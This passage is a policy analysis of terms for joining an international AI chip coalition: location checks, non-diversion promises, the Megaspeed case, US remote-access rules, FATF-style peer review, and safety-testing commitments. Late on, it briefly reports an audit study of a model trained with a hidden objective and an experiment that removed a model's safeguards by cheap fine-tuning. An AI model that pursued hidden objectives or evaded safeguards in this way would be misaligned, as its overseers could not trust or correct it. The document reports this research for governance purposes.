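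The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough producers to start. Their leverage should last beyond the first shipment because chips go out of date too quickly for buyers to rely on a stockpile. Belfield also limits the scope to state-of-the-art AI chips, which are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires far more, because it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about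 4 × 10²⁴, so members would have to give up training at a scale companies have already reached.

Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s fill about two ordinary servers, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak at low precision, the 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². The limit would therefore make a secret run on the prohibited scale very slow, but smaller runs that needed approval could still go unnoticed.

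Because the limit is so low, inspectors could not concentrate on a few huge data centres. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find chips, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to them. States that stayed out could face sanctions, and the coalition might disrupt their projects. A government that shares MIRI's fear of human extinction could accept all this, because its main benefit would be that every other state was restrained too. Other governments would take on an enormous burden for almost no benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not currently exist.

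### Objections and replies

Suppliers have argued that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed and for which there is no written record. Whether or not his account is accurate, a company that requires its foreign customers to use location software can't easily maintain that such software is infeasible, although it is still unclear how well it works against a determined smuggler.

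Cost is a weaker objection to location checks than to most of the alternatives. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found location signals to be the cheapest option under the Act, and that MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest to evade. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) reports that three firms that develop location technology say verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The firms acknowledge that they would profit from the mandate. There is no good basis for estimating the cost of hardware controls that engineers have yet to design.

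Nvidia has also said that diversion is too small to matter, "a drop in the ocean" next to China's own capacity. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, equal to about a tenth of China's capacity for training AI. Estimates of smuggling are bound to be rough, but diversion on that scale would be worth some effort to prevent.

Sovereignty is a more serious problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud sites with GPUs. Most governments therefore already depend on foreign compute, and a standard that foreign officials write and verify would deepen that dependence. Belfield accepts that his agreement could look like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states that are allowed a dangerous technology from states that are not, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it.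 His reply to China is that export controls already cut it off, whereas the agreement would offer a way back. That is a fair reply to China, but it does little for a state that can buy chips now and would face new conditions under the agreement.

Gomes, whose main subject is restrictions on downloadable AI models, warns that when states restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to smugglers and unsupervised providers. He nevertheless supports attestation in chips under a multilateral body. Location checks suit that arrangement well because any member could run its own servers and test the replies itself, though it would still have to trust the manufacturer with the keys.

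Many governments would also worry that America could remotely disable any chip that reports to it. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia's security chief responded with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, and the Chip Security Act would not require a shut-off either. But Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, and Belfield's third phase could include remote enforcement. A government that accepts location checks has reason to ask what further controls might follow, particularly after the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

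A founder could address this by requiring hardware with no shut-off function and letting members inspect the design. That would reassure applicants far more than a promise not to use a shut-off function. But the coalition would lose the only measure here that works after a chip has gone missing. Location verification can show that a chip has left Johor, but it cannot recover the chip.

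## Promises that chips will not be passed on

A non-diversion assurance is a buyer's promise to its supplier, or one government's promise to another, that chips will not be passed on. It establishes in advance who is responsible if a location check fails and a chip is missing. Smugglers would sign one too, so most of its value comes from what officials can do afterwards.

### From signature to penalty

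Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 1,000 advanced chips from an American supplier. It first signs an end-user statement naming the recipient, site and purpose, and promising not to resell or move the chips without permission. It must also disclose who owns it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, requires a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates, so a smuggler needs a buyer that appears to have no Chinese parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

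BIS can demand further promises. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, includes a condition that the recipient will screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Since November 2026, suppliers shipping without a licence have also had to warn foreign data centres that they will need authorisation if they start serving restricted customers on a large scale after the chips are installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

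The second stage is the import record. The exporter reports the shipment to American authorities, and Malaysian customs officers record what arrives. If the exporter reported 1,000 chips and the importer declared 600, someone should ask about the other 400. But the governments can notice the gap only if they share their records, and matching records show only that the chips reached the port.

A company in Malaysia might want to send 200 of its chips to another country. American law requires a licence for many such re-exports, even when neither party is American. American officials cannot stop a lorry on its way to a Malaysian port, but Malaysia can if it bans unlicensed re-export and its customs officers look for chips.

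The fourth stage is the end-use check, in which officials visit the site after delivery to see whether the chips are there and who is using them. A company can agree to give access to its site and records, but American investigators generally also need the host government's consent to work in the country.

Finally, breaking the promise has to carry a penalty. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled American goods, and prosecutors can charge the people involved. The receiving state can bring its own charges or seize the chips.

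A firm can only make promises about its own conduct, such as keeping the chips at one address and admitting inspectors. It cannot search someone else's warehouse or arrest a customer who lied to it. A firm's promise is also unreliable if the firm has little to lose. A shell company with $2 million in assets that can make $20 million from a single diverted shipment has no reason to fear a fine it could never pay. A government needs to be able to hold the people behind the company accountable, and if they live abroad it needs another government's help.

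### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how slow enforcement of these promises can be. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Bloomberg found that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between Megaspeed's founding in 2023 and November 2025. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to Chinese customers. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance.

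Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the timeline from a November 2026 joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

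Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It will review licence applications for them under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The supplier had cut Megaspeed off about 17 months before the government did. The listing also followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, which had drawn attention to the company. Khaleej Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that Washington had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A buyer cannot easily judge how seriously to take a penalty that depends on relations with a third country.

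The official record does not prove diversion. An Entity List decision is an administrative finding that a company acts against American interests, and it requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) that Singapore had questioned the executive earlier but found no basis for prosecution. He added that Singapore's current investigation concerns only whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law.

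That restriction is normal, but it means that the American, Singaporean and Malaysian governments cannot each follow the chips all the way on their own. American investigators can demand Nvidia's records, Singapore can question a company registered there, and Malaysia can inspect the data centres where Megaspeed's affiliates operate. The Standard's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Malaysia is investigating one of those affiliates, Speedmatrix, and that the Thai affiliate's registered address was a two-desk office in a coworking space. An end-user statement signed at such an address would give very little assurance about who will use the chips.

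### How many chips have gone missing

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, which Kellerman cites, is that 140,000 were smuggled to China in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that produced the estimate, gave a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Researchers have to work from indirect evidence, such as reported deals and resellers' offers. The range supports the claim that smuggling is a real problem, but it is too wide to show whether smuggling is rising or falling from year to year.

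Criminal cases offer a second way to judge the scale of smuggling. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At the 2025 server prices in the previous section, an H100 cost about $31,000, including its share of the server. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the cases cover the equivalent of at least about 64,000 H100s. These are allegations, probably spread over several years, and they involve only the people investigators caught. Malaysian customs officers also intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026, but that is weak evidence of how many they missed.

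At the same price, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would equal nearly 150,000 H100s. The true number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and some of the money would have gone to other equipment. Most or all of those chips may still be where they should be. But Megaspeed's purchases alone were about as large as the central estimate for all smuggling in 2024, so a thorough inventory of its chips could considerably change estimates of total smuggling.

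These figures also leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that they have been able to do so in places including Southeast Asia. Much of this was legal before November 2026, so it would not appear in smuggling statistics even if it helped to train the same models.

### What the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have promised

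The UAE has the most generous terms of the three. It signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States in May 2025, and BIS changed its regulations accordingly in July 2026. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology and to match its own AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

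In return, UAE government agencies and certain approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Everyone else in the country still needs one, including state-owned companies that BIS has not approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the ten approved companies. Eight are American, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The other two are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its cloud business Core42. Both must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status.

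That deadline suggests that the US government would rather rely on companies under its own jurisdiction than on a foreign government's promise. American courts and regulators can act directly against an American company, but they need the UAE's help to act against an Emirati one.

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Those checks now matter more because officials don't review licence-free shipments in advance. Restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved recipients. The list of recipients is public, but the criteria for joining it are vague. BIS will assess a company's "compliance capabilities and track record" case by case, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process "undefined".

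The investment promise does nothing to prevent diversion. Like the joining fee discussed earlier, it does not show that a government is reliable, because a rich government that intended to tolerate smuggling could also afford it.

Much less is public about Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and the same amount to G42. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements under BIS supervision, but the announcement did not detail them. The July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE, so Saudi buyers did not get its licence-free access.

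Since July 2025 Malaysia's own rules have required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The trade ministry says that Speedmatrix, for instance, may bring its own chips into the country but may not export them. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

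Power use is a helpful check on import records. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a company that declares 8,000 of them should draw about 10 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If its meter never goes above 3 megawatts, either the chips are idle or many of them are somewhere else, and an inspector has a good reason to visit. A careful smuggler could run older servers to keep power use up, but that would cost money, and an inspector would find the wrong machines on the racks.

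| State | Promise or control | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Prevent diversion; match investment in US AI infrastructure | BIS, with an officer in the country, and UAE authorities | Approved recipients, but no detailed test for approval |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting by Humain | BIS | The approval and the maximum number of chips |
| Malaysia | Export permit; disclosure of GPU imports and power use | Malaysian trade and customs officials | The permit requirement and the minister's announcement |

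Of the three, only Malaysia's controls clearly address the re-export of AI chips, though BIS also praises the UAE's general trade controls. A permit requirement deters smugglers only if officials enforce it. The five interceptions show that Malaysian customs officers are checking shipments and that smugglers still try the route.

### The destination list of November 2026

Despite its efforts, Malaysia was on the next American list. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule, published three days later, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said the five presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the total is now about 45. Another part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve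 Chinese customers.

BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company's access to chips therefore depends partly on its government's record, which gives companies a reason to lobby for better customs enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions.

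The licence requirement for the five does not apply when the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore get chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exception makes some sense if the aim is to ensure that American prosecutors can reach someone. But because it depends on nationality, a Malaysian company cannot qualify however careful it is. The exception also gives American firms a commercial advantage, which makes it harder for Washington to present the list as purely a security measure.

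Summaries of the rule differ on the UAE. Several mention only the five countries, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved recipients. According to Legal 500, these terms preserve the UAE's favourable treatment, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of approval.

The July rule largely explains the difference. BIS had moved the UAE out of the country group that made its chip imports subject to licences, but kept enforcing the requirement for recipients it had not approved. The November rule then abolished the worldwide licence requirement left over from the Diffusion Framework, so BIS probably had to name the UAE separately to keep the July arrangement in force. If so, the UAE is not a sixth country on the diversion-risk list, and its companies face much the same terms as before.

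The list includes Singapore, one of Pax Silica's seven original signatories. Less than a year after it signed, its companies needed licences that they had not needed before, so founding membership does not exempt a country from American chip controls. Japan and South Korea, which also signed at the start, are not among the five, but they did not need these licences before Pax Silica existed either, so membership does not explain their exemption. The UAE, also a member, has better terms, but BIS justified those terms by military cooperation, investment and the UAE's own export controls.

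Membership still has its other benefits. The listing also does not show that Singapore's government broke a promise. Singapore is a major shipping and business hub, which makes it attractive to smugglers whatever its government intends, and its police took part in the Megaspeed check.

Washington could still give membership some value. There appears to be no stated test for getting off the list. BIS could publish one based on things a government controls, such as a re-export law, shared customs records and prompt access for inspectors. Pax Silica members that passed could then come off the list, and Singapore would have a strong reason to go first.

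## Customer screening by data centres

A data-centre company in Johor could keep every promise in its end-user statement and still give a Chinese company remote access, which is the use of a chip's computing power without possession of the chip. The Chinese company would rent the chips, train its model on them over the internet and download the result. The chips would stay at the licensed address and match the import records, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

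According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies took advantage of this. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Framework came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese creator, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres, many for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

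BIS became warier in May 2025, when it told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It still did not restrict ordinary commercial rental.

### What a data centre has to find out

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 800 chips for six months. The data centre first has to confirm that the company exists and that the person signing can act for it. It then has to trace who owns and controls the company, which is often harder. For example, a Chinese firm might own 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore customer. A screener who only multiplied the percentages would find a 36% minority stake and miss that the Chinese firm controls the customer through the holding company.

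Data centre operators also have to ask what the customer will do with the chips and for whom. They usually cannot see what a customer is computing, and a bank or hospital would object if they could. Operators can see how many chips are working together and for how long, which helps them distinguish a large training run from a busy website but does not show who will receive the finished model.

Finally, the data centre has to keep records and report suspicious answers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to write contracts that prohibit resale and restricted uses and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises them to keep a running total of the compute each group of related customers uses.

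### The American data-centre rule

The United States made some of this a practical necessity in November 2026, when BIS added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the US measure of a chip's computing power and can be added up across chips. The rule covers access by companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

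Much depends on what the supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier must also obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without that presumption, a supplier would be safest asking as little as possible.

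WilmerHale notes that even a data centre operator that did not help import the chips needs authorisation before it starts serving restricted companies on this scale. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the text of the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. American investigators can reach a site in Virginia themselves, but that may not satisfy a Malaysian operator that has lost a customer to one.

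Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video or product a user sees, are exempt. The data centre must provide the compute only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other content do not qualify. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so a customer that ranks videos could also train a chatbot, and the operator would have to monitor its workloads fairly closely to notice.

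Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk future export restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. BIS applies the deadline to "significant" computing power without defining the word, though it probably means the 12 million threshold. Katten also points out that, under the rule's introduction, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, which seems to contradict the exemption.

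A court might also strike down the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its legal authority to cloud services, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Screening duties that coalition members wrote into their own laws would survive an American court ruling against BIS.

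### Where the line falls

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

Access to 758 chips is just enough to cross the threshold. Renting out 700 provides about 11.1 million TPP, and renting out 800 provides about 12.7 million. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough.

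The threshold is lower than the one it replaced in the Diffusion Framework, under which a customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. It still leaves a Chinese developer room for serious work, because it limits how many chips a company can use at once but not how long it can use them. At the rate assumed earlier for secret training runs, 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 757 H100s would need about two months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-R1 took. That rate is optimistic, and the largest models need far more compute.

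An older control covers some of the cases below it. BIS now says that a licence requirement dating from 2023 applies whenever a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its compute. The two tests can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Share | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% | No | Yes |
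| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | No | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | Yes | No |

Only the middle row escapes both. (The table assumes a single customer. Law firms' summaries differ on whether two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 chips each would count together. WilmerHale describes a total for all restricted companies, while Katten describes the threshold in terms of one company.)

BIS maintains that the 50% test has applied all along and encourages companies that broke it to report themselves. Many had understood from BIS's earlier advice that renting was allowed, and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about BIS's claim. Whatever its legal merits, the claim gives foreign governments a reason to be cautious about accepting American conditions, since officials could later announce that a condition had always meant something stricter.

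### Getting round the count

If a customer rents 700 H100s at each of two linked data centres, the rule counts all 1,400. Holland & Knight describes linked data centres as separate sites that physical or digital networks join into a single pooled resource, so dividing one cluster between two buildings does not reduce the count.

If the customer instead rented from two unrelated operators with no such connection, each rental would be below 12 million TPP, and neither would exceed 50% if each site had at least 1,400 chips. Splitting the chips this way would slow a large training run, because they have to exchange data constantly and a slow connection holds them all up. It matters much less when the customer only wants to run a finished model for its users. To catch this customer, somebody would have to see both rental records. Suppliers must be able to show BIS what they collected, but data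 centres appear to have no general duty to report each customer's total. A coalition could create such a duty, much as it could create a register of chips.

Resellers can hide how many chips a restricted company uses. Suppose four brokers in Singapore each rent 200 chips at the same site and pass them all to one Chinese company. A simple count would show four small, unrestricted customers, but under the rule all 800 chips count as the Chinese company's, because the rule covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or through others. It also covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it.

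In theory, that leaves brokers very little room to evade the rules, but the data centre first has to learn that the Chinese company exists. If a broker refuses to name its clients, the data centre cannot answer its supplier, and the presumption of knowledge stops the sale. The presumption is much less effective if the broker names four convincing but false clients, because the supplier then has complete records and no obvious reason to doubt them. The supplier and the data centre also both earn money from the rental, so neither has much reason to question a plausible answer.

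### The Financial Action Task Force

Banks had the same weakness, and governments dealt with it by checking one another's supervision. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Several of its 40 recommendations closely resemble the duties above: banks should identify their customers, find out who really owns them, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The Treasury Department leads the American delegation to FATF and, according to BIS, directed the writing of the November rule together with the National Security Council. FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies rather than as FATF members.

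Officials from other governments evaluate each country. They read its laws, visit for around two weeks and interview regulators, police and banks. They then rate separately whether the country has adopted each FATF recommendation and whether its system works in practice. The second rating covers 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators can find a company's real owner. The member governments debate the report before FATF publishes it.

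Every country must then report on its progress, and those with serious weaknesses do so more often. The weakest usually get about a year to improve. If they don't improve enough, FATF can put them on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an agreed plan to fix the problems. For countries on its "black list", where Iran and North Korea have spent many years, FATF calls for extra checks or financial countermeasures. A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its plan and evaluators have visited to confirm that the changes are real. The United Arab Emirates did this between 2022 and 2024. FATF can also suspend a member, as it did Russia in 2023, but most of its influence comes from the lists.

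The five countries on the American chip list, by contrast, have no agreed plan to complete.

### What listing achieves

The political scientist Julia Morse provided some of the best evidence that FATF's lists change laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she compared when countries criminalised terrorist financing and found that listing significantly increased the number that did so. She argues that banks treat a listing as information about risk and move business elsewhere, so a non-compliant country loses business even if no other government punishes it. An International Monetary Fund study by Kida and Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), supports her claim that listed countries lose business. It estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

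FATF does not choose countries at random, so some of those it listed may have faced other pressure to legislate. One might still expect a similar effect on data centres, because they are expensive and mostly rely on borrowed money.

Katten already advises lenders to include export-control checks when deciding whether to finance a data centre. A lender would probably charge more for a loan, or refuse it, in a country that evaluators had publicly downgraded.

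Morse's result is about laws, which a country can pass without enforcing. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that about half of the countries evaluated had adequate laws for identifying the owners of companies, but only 9% were doing so effectively. This is discouraging for AI coalitions, because screening chip customers depends most on tracing ownership.

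Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the same step in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent thousands of emails to company-formation firms around the world, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A coalition that judged applicants by reputation could easily misjudge how well they screen customers.

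Poorer states also complain about the burden of money-laundering rules. Sharman argued in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) that developing countries adopted them largely because of outside pressure and concern for their reputations, with little evidence that the rules were worth the expense. Banks may also stop serving a small, poor country because checking its customers costs more than the business is worth. FATF partly accepted the complaint in 2024, when it changed its criteria so that the poorest countries are less likely to be listed and have more time to improve before they are.

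The 12 million threshold gives small data centres some relief, since one with 500 H100s and no linked sites cannot exceed it. Its supplier still has to ask about the 50% test, and its government would still need trained supervisors and a reliable company register. Richer members could pay for those, and could also have evaluators pose as customers, as Findley and his colleagues did, and try to rent 800 chips through a shell company. Such a trial would cost little, and a government could not pass it just by adopting a law.

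## Safety testing commitments as an entry term

Chip security, non-diversion promises and customer screening deal with where chips are and who uses them. An approved user could follow all of these rules and still release an AI model that helps people write malware or make a biological weapon. Safety testing commitments are meant to find such abilities before release.

Developers do most of the safety testing because they have the models. But a coalition admits governments, so it first has to decide what a government can promise about models it mostly doesn't own.

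### What a government can promise

The most basic promise a member government can make is to require developers under its jurisdiction to test their models. Belfield describes how this requirement could tighten over time. Developers would first notify the government of very large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment before starting one. They would share the results of their own safety tests, then let independent evaluators run tests too. Eventually a regulator could delay a release until the developer did more testing or added safeguards. A government could stop at any of these stages and still claim to require testing, so the membership terms would have to specify which stage members must reach.

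A government can also require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models, and the kind of access affects what evaluators can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

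A third promise is to run a competent national institute where evaluators can repeat a developer's tests and notice mistakes in them. Governments can then agree to accept one another's results. Otherwise a developer that sells in 20 countries could face 20 sets of tests. Electrical goods had the same problem. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the International Electrotechnical Commission organises peer reviews among testing bodies and does not let countries repeat one another's tests.

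The hardest testing commitment to keep is the promise to act on a failed test. Suppose a country's only frontier company has spent $2 billion on a model, and a week before release the national institute finds that the model can plan attacks on power grids. A government that has promised to act on the result has to delay the release while foreign competitors go ahead with theirs. If it has promised only to require testing, it can take no action without breaking its commitment.

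### States with no frontier developer

Most applicants would never face that choice. Gomes points out that only a few countries have the computing power, energy and skilled people to develop frontier models. The others would give up almost nothing by promising to regulate frontier developers, so by the earlier argument about signals, the promise shows almost nothing about their reliability.

The term can still matter in these countries, because companies there can download and modify open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The models in that experiment are old, but he also cites a 2025 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. A model that passed every test in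 its home country could therefore be made unsafe in another country the same day.

A state without a frontier developer could require firms to retest a powerful model after they modify it. It could also agree to apply the coalition's rules to any frontier developer that later moves there, so that companies cannot avoid tests by relocating.

| Promise | Evidence that a government keeps it | What it means without a frontier developer |
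|---|---|---|
| Require testing | A law in force, with penalties | Firms retest powerful models after modifying them |
| Give evaluators access | Independent reports on real models | Access to modified models and records of local incidents |
| Run a competent institute | Its tests find problems that others confirm | A small or shared team that tests in local languages |
| Accept others' results | No duplicate tests | Reliance on the institute in the developer's home country |
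| Act on a failed test | Releases it has delayed or changed | Power to restrict a model that failed elsewhere |

Few governments could make all five promises today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed the preparations of 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed, or for reporting incidents. The assessment is not meant as a ranking, and public documents may miss some of what security agencies do. Even so, a coalition that demanded everything in the table now would probably turn away states it wanted.

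### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a way to make such promises enforceable, which they call jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify a country's system of oversight, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. It would work roughly like this:

1. A group of states, possibly a small one at first, sets up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
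2. The IAIO develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
3. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it licenses large models, the firms that train them and large data centres.
4. A national regulator supervises the companies. A state that lacks the staff can ask the IAIO to monitor them, but it has to impose any penalties itself.
5. The IAIO examines whether the state has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and then decides whether to certify it.
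6. Certified states refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.

Trager and colleagues suggested licensing thresholds of, for example, 10²⁴ operations to train a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations, so the model threshold would now cover many models well behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected that regulators would have to adjust it.

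Trager and colleagues also suggest that states should have to put the trade restrictions into their own law before the IAIO certifies them. Normally, each member would rather leave others to punish a violator, since those that punish it lose trade. Under this rule, if one of 20 certified states lost its certificate, the other 19 would already have laws blocking its products and would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. The drawback is that a large market could leave and prompt others to follow. The paper acknowledges that the departure of a few key markets might reduce the agreement to a weaker version, if it survived at all.

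The IAIO would certify governments partly to protect commercial and military secrets. International inspectors who examined a leading AI company closely enough to judge its safety would learn things that rival states badly want to know. National regulators would inspect companies instead, but the IAIO would then depend on a government that might go easy on its most valuable company. Auditing results as well as laws, as FATF does for money laundering, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

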